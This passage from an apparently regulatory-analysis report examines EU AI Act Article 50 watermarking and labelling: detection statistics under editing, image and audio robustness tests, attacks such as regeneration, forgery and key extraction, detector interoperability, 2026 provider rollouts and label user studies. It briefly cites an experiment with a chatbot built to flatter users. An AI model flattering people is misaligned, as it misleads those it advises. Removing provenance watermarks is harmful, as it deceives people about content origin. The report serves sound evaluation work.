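Take a text in which C is 0.5, as if two tokens were equally likely at every step. The bias is 0.125, so 62.5% of the tokens should have the value 1. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, Delbianco and colleagues have the detector report a mark only if the share of 1s exceeds one half by more than √(ln(1/α)/2n), where n is the number of tokens it can score. The expected score of a marked text reaches this threshold when:

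n = ln(1/α) / (2ε²ρ²)

With a false positive limit of 1%, unedited text needs about 148 tokens. After someone replaces 10% of the tokens, the expected share of 1s falls from 62.5% to 57.4%, and the text needs about 423. The required length nearly triples because the formula squares the surviving signal. The detector cannot score the first four tokens, so the full texts would need about 152 and 427 tokens.

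The Code's duty to watermark free-form text starts at 200 tokens, between these two lengths. At either length, the average score only just reaches the detection threshold, so the detector would miss about half of texts. In this model, it would find the mark in about two-thirds of unedited 200-token texts and in roughly 15% of those with one token in ten replaced. Guaranteeing 95% detection with the same method requires 481 scorable tokens for unedited text and 1,380 for edited text. More predictable text needs far more tokens. If C were 0.9, unedited text would need almost 3,700 for even odds of detection.

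These figures are conservative. The threshold comes from a general mathematical bound, and at 200 tokens it produces a false positive rate of about 0.1%, well below the permitted 1%. With a tighter approximation, also from Delbianco and colleagues, 95% detection takes 253 tokens before editing and 724 after. The simplified watermark also makes only one comparison per token, whereas Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds of comparisons, arranged like a knockout tournament. Each round adds evidence, although later rounds add less, so a deployed detector that combines them should need less text.

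How much of the signal survives also depends on where the edits fall. The formula assumes that the replaced tokens are scattered at random. If someone instead rewrites 20 consecutive tokens in a 200-token text, the change affects only 24 of the 196 scorable positions, and 88% of the signal survives. A test standard that specified only "10% substitution" would let two laboratories get very different results from the same watermark.

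### Edited text in simulation

Delbianco and colleagues checked their formulas by generating artificial text with a single-round watermark, mostly with a weaker bias than in the example above (0.095 on average). They measured how much random substitution the detector could tolerate while finding 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. With 1,000 scorable tokens, the limit was 7.9%, as the formula predicted. With 4,000, it was 19.7%, against a prediction of 19.9%.

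They also tested a shortcut that counts the tokens that survive editing and assumes each keeps its full bias. The shortcut overestimates robustness because the detector can't identify and exclude the damaged tokens, which dilute the score. With 4,000 tokens, it would have certified the watermark for 36% substitution, almost twice the true limit. A provider could make this mistake in good faith, and a laboratory could expose it with a simple substitution test.

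The simulated detector could also return "inconclusive". At 200 tokens and 10% substitution, it confirmed the mark in only 24% of marked texts and was inconclusive for about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed 90%. With 1,600 tokens and 15% substitution, 5% of results were inconclusive for the less predictable texts and 52% for the more predictable ones. A provider that reported only the length of its test texts would therefore omit their predictability, which also strongly affects the result.

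The most worrying result concerned calibration, in which a provider uses sample texts to set its thresholds. When Delbianco and colleagues calibrated the detector on unedited text and tested it on text with 15% substitution, it wrongly ruled out the mark in 80% to 99.8% of marked texts, instead of the intended 10%. A provider that calibrates only on unedited output from its own chatbot would risk the same errors.

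The simulation did not include paraphrasing, translation or inserted words, and its artificial text lacked the structure of real language. Its results support the formulas for random substitution but cannot show how well a commercial detector works on an edited email.

### Routine damage to images, audio and video

Watermarks for pictures and sound usually carry a message with a fixed number of bits. Researchers often report the share of bits that the detector reads correctly, where 50% is no better than chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this share after routine processing for watermarks that anyone can download. The table gives some of their results.

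| Content | Alteration | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Image | JPEG compression at quality 75 | 99% for PixelSeal at its best-scoring setting |
| Image | Crop to the middle half of each side | 50–51% for Video Seal and a version of TrustMark, 83% for PixelSeal, 96% for WAM |
| Audio | MP3 at 128 kb/s | 99.7% for AudioSeal, 100% for WavMark |
| Audio | Conversion to 8 kHz, roughly telephone quality, and back | 99.9% for AudioSeal's base version, 51% for its streaming version |
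| Video | Common H.264 compression | 98% on average for PixelSeal and 99% for Video Seal at default strength, but 95% and 92% on their worst clips |

Most of these watermarks survived compression, but some failed completely after a crop or a change of sampling rate. Averaging the results over all alterations would hide these failures. A stronger watermark was not always more robust. Video Seal did worse at its highest setting than at a medium setting after every kind of processing, and the highest setting also visibly damaged the video. The video results come from only six short clips, so they are weak evidence about video in general.

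The share of correct bits is a poor substitute for a detection rate. PixelSeal read 99% of the bits after JPEG compression but recovered the whole 256-bit message in only 32% of the images. Recovering the whole message would matter if each image carried its own serial number. For Article 50(2), a provider could put the same message in every image, and the detector would only have to check whether enough bits match it. Kazempourradi and colleagues required 167 matches out of 256, and all 85 images met that threshold.

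A detector with high bit accuracy can also raise too many false alarms, so the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) treats the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate as the better measure. TrustMark's built-in detector, for example, reports a mark whenever its error correction produces a valid message, which sometimes happens by chance with random bits. In tests on four copies of each unmarked image, it wrongly reported a mark in at least one copy for 6% to 15% of the images, depending on the detector version. When Kazempourradi and colleagues instead compared the same bits with the expected message, they got no false positives. A laboratory should therefore test the detector that the public will use, including its decision rule.

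### AI editing and deliberate attacks

If the advertising agency uses a second image generator to make the sky sunnier, the first provider's watermark may survive even though the Code does not protect it. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight watermarks against five AI editing methods, with detection thresholds set for a false positive rate of about 1%. Most of the watermarks alter the random noise from which an image generator starts.

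At the main settings, seven of the watermarks were still detectable in at least 98.6% of images after editing alone, while Tree-Ring, an early design, was detectable in 63% to 80%. The differences grew when Lee and Cho then applied each of seven further kinds of processing, such as blurring or JPEG compression. Average detection of Tree-Ring fell to between 36% and 47%, and two others fell to as low as 80% and 82%, but four stayed above 99%. After five successive edits, detection of Tree-Ring was down to 6%. People often edit, compress and share the same picture, and a test of single alterations would have missed much of this decline.

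Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, ran a broader test of 32 image watermarks against 34 alterations and attacks, at a calculated false positive rate of 0.01%. No watermark withstood all 34, but many modern ones tolerated moderate compression, blurring and small crops. Rotation by anything other than a right angle defeated many of them because the detector could no longer locate the pattern. Regeneration, in which another AI model rebuilds the picture, did the most damage.

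Watermarks added to a finished picture were especially vulnerable to regeneration. Some built in during generation held up much better, and Abud and colleagues recommend this type wherever the provider can use it. This affects what is technically feasible under Article 50(2), because a company that controls its own image generator can build the mark in, while one that buys pictures from another firm's generator may have to add it afterwards.

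Overwriting can happen without bad intent. If two providers use the same watermarking product, the second mark may erase the first when a user moves a picture from one system to the other. Abud and colleagues found that most watermarks could not survive a second application of the same method, though those with secret keys could if the second key was different. If the second mark did erase the first, the picture would still be marked as artificial, but a detector would attribute it to the wrong generator.

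Someone can forge a watermark by copying a provider's mark onto a real photograph to make it look AI-generated, or onto an offensive text to discredit the provider. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) treats forgery as a separate risk from removal. A robustness score based only on whether marks survive would not measure this risk, so a watermark that is easy to copy could still score well.

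### What the impossibility results prove

Several mathematical results limit what any watermark can achieve. Delbianco and colleagues discuss a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong watermarking is impossible in general. Under its assumptions, an attacker who can alter a text and check that its quality remains good can eventually remove the watermark, so no provider can promise a watermark that survives every attack that preserves quality.

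The proof does not establish how much effort removal takes, or whether a particular watermark survives a particular alteration. Researchers have since built text watermarks that are proven to resist specified kinds of editing. A standard can reasonably require a watermark to survive random substitution of 10% of a 2,000-token text, even though a determined attacker could remove it.

Another result, by Sadasivan and colleagues, limits how well a detector can tell AI text from human text. The limit depends on the total variation distance d between the two, which is 0 if they follow the same statistical distribution and 1 if they never overlap. For one AI text and one human text chosen at random, the chance that a detector gives the AI text the higher score is at most 1/2 + d − d²/2. This limit is 87.5% when d is 0.5. As d approaches 0, the detector can do no better than a coin toss.

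This is a serious problem for software that tries to recognise AI text by its style, because language models are getting better at writing like people. It is less serious for watermarks, which deliberately add a difference that can be detected with the key. The difference is clearer in longer texts, and editing reduces it. The result does not make watermarking pointless, but it gives a standard good reason to specify how long its test texts are and how they are edited.

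Lee and Cho report that Zhao and colleagues proved that regeneration removes image watermarks that change the picture only within a limited mathematical distance. Watermarks built into the generation process can change a picture's whole composition, so they may fall outside this limit. That would fit the measurements by Abud and colleagues.

These results also help to interpret the words "as far as this is technically feasible" in Article 50(2). A provider can credibly cite them in reply to an authority that expects a mark nobody can remove. A provider whose mark disappears after ordinary JPEG compression cannot use them as an excuse, because Kazempourradi and colleagues found several free watermarks that survive such compression.

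### What a test standard must fix

According to Schmitt and colleagues, the existing ISO standards on AI management, trustworthiness and bias do not specify how to verify a label on generated content. A new standard would have to settle at least the following matters.

**Datasets.** The test content should resemble what the system produces and what people will submit to the detector. Even small differences in content can affect the results. In the image tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, most of the learned watermarks did worst on a set of small photographs, and TrustMark produced false positives most often on high-dynamic-range pictures. The standard should therefore require results for the worst-performing type of content as well as the average. Text tests need several languages and subjects, and both predictable and unpredictable passages. If all the test files were public, providers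 could tune their watermarks to them, so laboratories might need to keep some files secret.

For each alteration used in a test, the standard should name the operation, its severity, the software and the order of any combination, because "cropping" or "compression" alone is too vague. For text, it should also specify whether the replaced words are scattered or consecutive. Hardware can affect the result too. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same 13 marked files on two kinds of processor and got different bits for two of them, because the two machines converted the colours differently. A standard could prevent this by specifying the conversion exactly.

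The published tests use false positive limits ranging from 1% to one in a million, so their detection rates are not directly comparable. If a platform checks ten million unmarked photographs a day, a rate of 1% produces 100,000 false reports, 0.01% produces 1,000, and one in a million produces ten. False positives also accumulate across detectors, so someone who checks an unmarked picture with 50 independent detectors, each with a rate of 1%, has about a 40% chance of at least one false report.

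A very low limit on false positives can increase the number of missed marks. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) recommends a limit of one in a million, and argues that holding this rate across all attacks matters far more than achieving an extremely low rate under a few. This limit seems sensible for images, where detectors have many bits to compare, but it may be too strict for short texts, where a detector could report an inconclusive result instead.

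Finding no false matches in a small test is weak evidence that the rate of false matches is low. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared four versions of each of 85 unmarked images with the expected message and found no false matches. The versions of one image are not independent, so the test counts as only 85 samples, and the true rate could be as high as 4.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory would need to test 3,688 different unmarked images and find no false matches. It would need about 37,000 images for a limit of 0.01% and about 3.7 million for a limit of one in a million.

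Testers often calculate very low false-positive rates instead of measuring them, on the assumption that unmarked content produces random bits. This is reasonable if the detector compares many bits with a known message, but the standard should also require a large test on real content to check the assumption. Measuring detection rates takes fewer files. If a detector finds the mark in 95 of 100 marked pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. With 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 93.5% to 96.3%.

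Watermarks need retesting because a new version of the generator can change how predictable its text is, and a new detector can have a different error rate. Delbianco and colleagues would treat any material change to the generator, tokenizer, detector or calibration as a new version. A standard could require a short test after each change and a full one at fixed intervals. It would also need a way to add newly discovered attacks without repeating the whole drafting procedure, perhaps by listing them in a separate document.

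### Published proposals for a common test

None of the proposals so far covers all of this, but they complement each other fairly well.

| Proposal | Content | False positive limit | Most useful feature | What a standard would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | Images, audio and video | One in a million, by calculation where the message is long enough | A pass mark that also applies to the worst group of content | Deliberate attacks on watermarks, and many more audio and video files |
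| Abud and colleagues | Images | 0.01%, by calculation | A wide range of alterations and attacks, including overwriting | A pass mark and a large test on unmarked images |
| Lee and Cho | Images | About 1%, mostly measured | Separate results for AI editing and later processing | A stricter limit and more source images |
| Delbianco and colleagues | Text | Chosen by the provider, 1% in the simulation | A certificate listing the conditions in which the results hold | Common limits and tests on real text |

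Kazempourradi and colleagues use the pass mark closest to the simple limit in the toy standard EN 71-1. They require an image watermark to keep 95% of its bits after JPEG compression at quality 75, both on average and in the worst group. At its lowest setting, Video Seal kept only 89% of its bits and failed, even though enough bits matched the expected message to detect the mark in every image. A standard should probably also set a fixed limit, but as a minimum true positive rate, which Video Seal would have met.

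Delbianco and colleagues give providers more freedom. Their certificate would name the exact system and list the languages, text lengths, levels of predictability and kinds of editing that the provider had tested, with error rates for each, including the failures. Every detector result would state whether the submitted text falls within those conditions. It would also explain that a positive result shows only that a particular provider's mark is present, and that a negative result does not prove human authorship. This is less misleading than a single score, but a provider could publish a complete certificate for a poor watermark.

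Souverain matches each of the four legal qualities to existing ways of evaluating text watermarks. He concluded in 2025 that no current approach met all four. This is a reason to set different requirements for text and images, since a single limit would be either unattainable for short texts or too easy to meet for images.

A clause for images that combines these ideas might, for example, require a detector to produce no false positives on 4,000 unmarked photographs and to find at least 950 of 1,000 marked pictures after each of ten specified alterations. It might also require separate results for deliberate attacks. Two laboratories applying such a clause could expect similar results. Measurements can inform the choice of 950, but it would still depend on a judgement about cost and acceptable risk.

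## Detecting marks across different providers

A reader sends a newspaper the picture of the two footballers. Its metadata is gone, and nobody in the newsroom knows which generator made it. The picture may still contain a watermark, but a detector usually recognises only its own provider's marks. The provider section of the Code has 103 signatories. IPTC described fact-checkers and researchers uploading images by hand to one company's system after another.

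A detection tool may miss another provider's marks even when both providers use the same watermarking technology. OpenAI marks its images with SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, but its public checking tool looks for SynthID marks from OpenAI. Images from Google's Gemini carry the same kind of watermark but would presumably produce no match.

### What the detection duty covers

A mark without an available detector does not comply with Article 50(2). In points 69 to 78 of the Guidelines, the European Commission also expects detection to be available to anyone who might be exposed to the content, with results that people can read.

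Article 50(5) requires information to reach people no later than their first exposure, which is difficult with an invisible mark. The Commission treats "first exposure" as the moment somebody opens the detector to check the content. The generator's provider therefore does not have to notify the newspaper's readers when they see the picture, but must make a working detector available to those who look for one.

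A provider may rely on another company's detector but must ensure that the detector complies and displays its results properly. Until shared standards emerge, a provider may use its own detector, provided it already works with those of other providers. This condition is hard to reconcile with the Code, which gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors. A company that has not signed the Code cannot claim the later date, but it could argue that interoperability was not yet technically feasible, since Bontcheva and colleagues wrote in the Code that the relevant standards existed only for signed metadata.

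### Following one query

IPTC's summary of the Code mentions two ways to connect detectors, routing and signposts. The Code also allows a shared detector run by a group of signatories, provided any other signatory can join, and any other solution that achieves comparable interoperability. A signatory needs to use only one of these four options.

With routing, the newspaper would upload the picture once:

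1. The newspaper's checking tool sends the picture to many providers' detectors through a common interface.
2. Each provider runs its own detector and returns the result in a common format.
3. The tool collects the results and shows the newspaper which detectors found a mark.

The search fails if the right provider's detector is offline or was never connected. Midjourney, for instance, is not on the list of signatories. Unless the tool lists the detectors that returned no result, the newspaper could mistake a missing result for a negative one. A common format does not make the results comparable, because one provider might accept a false positive rate of 1% and another a rate of one in a million. The chance of a false positive grows with each detector queried, so the tool would need each detector's rate.

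Routing also creates a lot of traffic. A platform that checked ten million pictures a day with 50 detectors would send 500 million queries. It would also give 50 companies a copy of every picture, including unpublished ones. Under the Code, providers may process these copies only for detection, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and must delete them immediately afterwards.

Adding a signpost to the picture avoids most of this traffic. The signpost is an additional mark that anyone can read, and it identifies which provider's detector to use. The newspaper's tool reads it and sends the picture only to that provider.

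But a crop might destroy the signpost and leave the main watermark intact. The tool would then have to query every provider's detector, or it might miss the watermark. Someone could also replace the signpost with one pointing to a different company, whose detector would correctly report none of its own marks. Copying a signpost onto a real photograph should do less harm if the tool waits for the detector's result and does not treat the signpost as proof.

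The Code requires that the connection method not weaken the other watermarks in the content. Providers would have to test whether signposts meet this requirement, since Abud and colleagues found that most image watermarks could not survive a second application of the same method. Signposts also seem poorly suited to text, because a 200-token answer has little room for one signal, and a second would compete for the same word choices.

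A sensible tool would look for a signpost first and route the query only if it found none. The Code allows this combination but does not require it. If one provider chose routing, another signposts and a third a shared detector, all three could comply, but the newspaper would still need a tool that supported every method. A standard could fix this by specifying a single format for queries and results, including the detector's error rate and a separate response for "no answer".

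### Secret keys and local detection

The European Commission would ideally like detectors to run on people's own devices, even on isolated networks. A newspaper could then check a leaked document without sending it to the company whose chatbot may have written it. Signed metadata already allows this, because anyone can check a signature with the public key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

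Watermarks such as SynthID-Text normally use the same secret key to embed and detect the mark. If a provider put that key into a downloadable detection program, someone could extract it and write text that carried the provider's mark. They could also keep rewording a marked text until the program no longer detected the mark.

Keeping the detector online protects the key, but people can still submit one reworded version after another. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to prevent such attacks with measures like rate limits. However, the groups that providers may never charge, such as journalists and researchers, are also entitled to unlimited requests, so providers have to rely on checking who these users are.

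Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, mention publicly detectable schemes as a possible solution. In these schemes, anyone with a public key can check a text but cannot forge the mark. This would make local detection much safer, although an attacker could still use the key to test whether an edit had removed the watermark. A standard for local detection would have to accept that risk in return for greater privacy.

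Under the Code, a provider may publish a specification, distribute software or run an online service, so detection does not have to be local. The Code encourages providers that run an online service to ask for only a derivative of the content that does not reveal the content's meaning. That would be difficult with SynthID-Text, because the detector needs the exact words.

Online services can also disappear. A signatory that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one can still read old marks. If it closes down without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities. The authorities could then check old pictures, but a newspaper might no longer be able to.

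### Restricted access to text detectors

The Code normally requires a provider to offer a public detector if the general public may see its content. For free-form text, however, the provider may limit access to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. It must lift this restriction once more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

This protects people from weak evidence, but it creates an imbalance. A university that suspects a student of submitting a chatbot's essay could qualify for access to the detector, but the student could not. The university can download a signed report with a hash of the text it checked. The hash would at least prove which version that was, but the student still couldn't run the detector on an earlier draft.

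The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, which call for detection to be available to people who may be exposed to the content. A signatory has a good defence, because the Commission assessed the Code as adequate. But neither the Code nor the Guidelines are binding, and a court could interpret Article 50(2) more strictly.

### Text marks from August to December 2026

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, with little public reaction. Anthropic attracted much more attention in August 2026 when it announced that its Claude models would watermark their text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a company's press release could contain an AI mark even if the company had used Claude only to tidy up or translate it.

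Anthropic said in *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) that it used a version of SynthID-Text that has no practical effect on quality, adds no hidden characters and carries no information about the user. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to the EU, and promised a detection service "soon". Anthropic's key can only test for Claude's involvement, so neither Google's detector nor Anthropic's can find the other company's mark.

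Within days, users objected that watermarking would degrade Claude's output, especially code, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool claiming to remove the watermark received more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although no published evidence showed that it worked. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reports Kalina Bontcheva's reply that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the Code's 200-token threshold excludes.

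The available evidence mostly supports her. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. For 500 prompts, they compared a watermarked answer with an unwatermarked one, and then two unwatermarked answers that differed only in their random starting point. The watermark changed the quality of prose no more than the random starting point did. On 364 programming problems, it had no measurable effect on one model's success rate and lowered the other's from 63.8% to 60.7%. These results may not apply to Claude, because Anthropic has not disclosed its settings.

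OpenAI followed on 5 October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and describes a phased approach in which researchers get detector access first. According to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026), the company's system, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can opt in through the API. An article written with ChatGPT in New York and published in Paris may therefore carry no mark.

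OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses of its text watermark. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of unaltered 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Nemecek and colleagues caught only 39% at the same length and false positive rate with the public version of SynthID-Text. This does not prove that OpenAI's watermark is better, because the two tests used different models and texts, and possibly different kinds of detector.

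According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude's text detector was in private preview by early December for eligible organisations, including media and researchers, and for selected companies that had to check their own output. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) had pointed out in November that most people still could not test text. Anyone could check files for Claude's signed metadata for free. OpenAI also had a public checker for images and audio, as its help page shows.

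Anthropic extended the watermark to many older models. For six of them, it warned that the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model chooses words. A company that builds a chatbot on one of these six could therefore release unmarked text by accident, and it would be responsible under Article 50(2).

Anthropic also marks translations, which the Commission exempts from the duty. Detecting a mark in a translated speech would therefore not rule out a human author or show that the law required the mark.

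### Whether outsiders can verify the marks

Nemecek and colleagues argue that the main failure is the lack of verification, and that watermarking itself is a smaller problem. Users could not prove that Claude's watermark harmed quality, and Anthropic could not prove otherwise to them. Article 50 does not require a shared test protocol, an independent audit or a detector outside the provider's control. Nemecek and colleagues therefore propose five requirements, which the Code and the authorities' powers meet only in part.

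| Proposed requirement | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score | Authorities can request access to signatories' marking and detection solutions | A duty to publish the outputs or show the score |
| Disclosure of the watermark's settings | Signatories must document how they carry out the Code | Public disclosure |
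| Accredited audits, including of secret keys | Signatories may involve independent experts | A mandatory audit and an accredited auditor |
| A shared evaluation protocol | The AI Office can endorse benchmarks | A protocol specific enough to run |
| A common interface for detectors | Signatories must adopt an interoperability solution by 2 February 2027 | A single interface for all of them |

They describe the law correctly but understate what the Code provides. They write that the provider will decide who may query its detector, but the Code lists groups that signatories must admit. They also apply the marking duty for prose to source code, which the Commission excludes. If the courts accept the Commission's reading, the near-random detection of watermarked code in their tests is less of a compliance problem than they suggest.

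If a provider gave each customer a different secret key, it could identify which customer a text came from by checking which key matched, without hiding any name in the text. Anthropic denies that its watermark or key can reveal anything about users, but an outsider cannot confirm this from the text. The European Commission says that providers should not process information about a content's creator for marking or detection, but it is still an open question who checks that providers follow this rule.

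An authority could legally verify marks independently without a change to the Act, since it can open a case on its own initiative and request access to a signatory's solutions. The AI Office, which supervises ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, could run the same test on all three and compare their text watermarks.

It would still be a weak substitute for regular audits. Neither the Act nor the Code obliges an authority to test a watermark before or after launch, and confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets an authority sees. The public might learn that a provider had passed a test without learning the error rates. A complaint could prompt an authority to examine a detector, but it would not let the accused student appeal a particular result. Nemecek and colleagues are therefore largely right about audits and public evidence.

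### The task forces' technical work

Under the Code, its provider task force would do much of the work needed to fill these gaps. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest that members develop public benchmarks and reference datasets, organise attacks on existing watermarks, help standardise the interfaces between detectors, and build detectors that work across several providers and run locally. All of this is voluntary, and companies may hesitate to reveal details of their own systems to competitors.

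A European Commission page available in September 2026 still said the task forces "will be set up". It is unclear whether they had produced a benchmark or a common interface by December. A separate task force of signatories to the code for general-purpose models had held its fourth meeting by July, but Uuk's summary of that meeting covers safety monitoring and copyright, not watermarks.

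## Labels and notices that people see

Few people who see the footballers' picture in an advertisement will run it through a detector, so most depend on the agency's label, just as people who write to a helpdesk chatbot depend on its notice. Article 50(5) requires both to be "clear and distinguishable" by the first exposure or interaction. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean noticeable, accessible and easy to understand, and "distinguishable" to mean easy to tell apart from other information and the surroundings. An inspector can measure some of these qualities with a screen and a stopwatch, but has to test a label on people to establish whether they notice and understand it.

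### The chatbot notice

Providers may choose how to tell people they are dealing with AI, but the European Commission considers several methods insufficient on their own. These include a sentence in the terms and conditions, a machine-readable mark, the word "assistant", and a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but AI companions, financial advice and systems that children use are likely to need reminders. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this.

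An inspector could check most of these requirements in an afternoon. She would open a new session, confirm that the notice appears before the first answer, and repeat the check with a screen reader. She could then ask in a hundred ways whether she is talking to a person, and a standard could require a truthful answer every time. Testing whether the system recognises a confused user is harder, because someone has to decide which test conversations show confusion.

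A notice that meets the requirements may have little effect on what people think of a chatbot or how far they follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A basic AI disclosure had no statistically detectable effect on their opinion of the chatbot. A warning about the flattery slightly lowered their moral trust in it (d = −0.18, or about a fifth of a standard deviation) but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. The legal purpose of the notice is to let people know that they are dealing with AI, and these results are not evidence that it fails to do so.

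### Where the Code puts labels

The deployer section of the Code, published by the European Commission (2026), requires signatories to use the EU icon or an equivalent label. The main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", both the same height. Signatories may use national-language letters only where a country's language laws rule out English. People must be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking on anything.

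| Content | Position of the label | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Image | On the picture, or on an overlay that appears to be part of it, clear of other elements | As soon as the picture appears |
| Video | The same, for example in the top right corner | At the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals |
| Audio | A short spoken disclaimer, plus a visual label if there is a screen | At the beginning; where appropriate, also at intervals and at least after interruptions |
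| Text on matters of public interest | Above the text, near the headline or in a notice at the start | When the reader reaches the text |
| Evidently artistic, satirical or similar work | Beside the work, in the credits, or on a ticket, leaflet or package | No later than first exposure |

The row for artistic works is inconsistent. The Code lists end credits as an example of a suitable place for the disclosure, but the audience has already seen the deepfake by then.

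The Code requires a label to stay visible long enough for people to notice it "under normal exposure conditions", but sets no minimum size, contrast or duration. It also does not specify how long the "regular intervals" should be. If a 60-second video showed its label for five seconds at the start and five seconds from the halfway point, only one screenshot in six would include the label, and 60% of ten-second clips would not show it at all. The Code encourages signatories to show the label throughout, which would solve this problem, but does not require it.

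### The EU icon

The EU icon is free to use and comes in three variants: "AI", "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED". The law firm Philip Lee gives an authentic photograph with a swapped face as an example that would need "MODIFIED". The footballers' picture would need "GENERATED", because the agency only wrote a prompt. If a designer then pastes in a photograph of a real shoe, neither description fits well. The agency could avoid the problem by using the plain "AI" icon, since the Code only encourages signatories to specify the type of AI involvement.

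The plain icon seems to be the weakest of the three. The European Commission had several designs tested on users in several member states. People noticed all of them fairly reliably, but variants with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. A standard could reasonably require such a word.

An agency can also use the official icon badly. The icons come in black, white and half-transparent versions, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*. A half-transparent white icon might be readable against a dark stadium roof but almost disappear against a white shirt. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) quotes the Commission's warning that using an icon "does not establish legal compliance by itself".

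Test results for one icon may not apply to another. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, offers its own set of icons in Slovenian, and deployers may design equivalents. Each new design would need at least a short test with people likely to see it.

### A test for one labelled video

Suppose the agency turns the footballers' picture into a 60-second video for social media. A standard could combine measurements of the video with a test on viewers. All the thresholds in the table are illustrative.

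| Property | Method | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Inspect the frames | Label visible from the first frame |
| Size | Measure it on a phone screen | Letters at least 4% of the picture's height |
| Contrast | Compare the letters with the background in every frame | At least 4.5:1 |
| Duration | Time it | Throughout the video |
| Obstruction | Play the video in each app where the agency publishes it | No button or caption covers the label |
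| Accessibility | Use a screen reader | The software announces the label before the video plays |
| Noticing | Ask viewers afterwards what they saw | At least 80% recall the label |
| Understanding | Ask what the label means | At least 80% answer that AI made or altered the video, and at most 10% that its message is false |

The contrast figure comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which use it for ordinary text. The Code encourages signatories to apply these guidelines or the European accessibility standard EN 301 549 where relevant. Two inspectors should get the same results for the first six rows, provided the standard specifies the phone and the version of each app.

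For the last two rows, a laboratory might show the labelled video to 300 people in an imitation social media feed without telling them that the study is about labels. Another 300 would see the video without the label, because some people will recall a label that was never there. If 240 of the first 300 recalled the label, the true rate could plausibly be between 75% and 84%. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate exceeds 80%, about 255 of them would need to recall it.

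The laboratory should also report results by age and digital skills, because an average of 80% could hide a much lower figure for one group. The European Commission expects deployers to consider children, older people and others who are easier to mislead when these groups are likely to see a deepfake. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), a German experiment with Instagram-style posts, found that how authentic people considered images varied with their age and internet skills.

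Testing every video on 600 people would be too expensive for a small agency. It could instead use a tested template that fixes the icon, its size and its position, and check that each video follows the template. In its contribution to the Code, the research group AlgoSoc recommended user testing before deployment. The final text does not require signatories to test their labels on people, even if they design their own.

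### Whether people notice labels in practice

In focus groups with 18 people in the EU and the United States, many participants had not noticed AI labels even on platforms that already used them (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*). The sample was small. Participants were also unusually interested in technology, so the general public may notice even less.

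Placement is probably part of the reason. In their audit of four platforms, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. Users had to open the post's description to see the rest. Of 31 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts with a visible mark in the content itself, 14 had only a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner.

The Code requires that people can recognise a label without clicking, so a label hidden in a description would not comply. The agency may use a platform's labelling tool only if the resulting label is clear and distinguishable, so it should check how the published post looks on a phone.

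### How labels affect belief

The Code describes labels as information about the origin of content, not its trustworthiness, but viewers do not fully separate the two. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States simulated social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "AI-generated" in the top right corner of the AI images, and for one group some of the labels were deliberately wrong.

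| Type of post | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | Rose from 82.1% to 84.9% |
| True claim with an AI image | Fell |
| False claim with a human-made image | Fell |
| True claim with a human-made image | No significant change |

Labels helped 28 more people in every thousand to reject a false claim with an AI image. But they also made people doubt true claims with AI images and believe more false claims with real photographs. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones. The difference was tiny (d = 0.05) and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do net harm. The evidence that people judge a claim partly by its label is much stronger.

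*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result for text. In an experiment on 3,861 people from a representative sample of British adults, those who saw an AI label on a news article considered it less accurate, but the label had limited wider effects. Honestly labelling a correct article could thus reduce some readers' trust in it, so newspapers have a reason to rely on the exception for editorial review.

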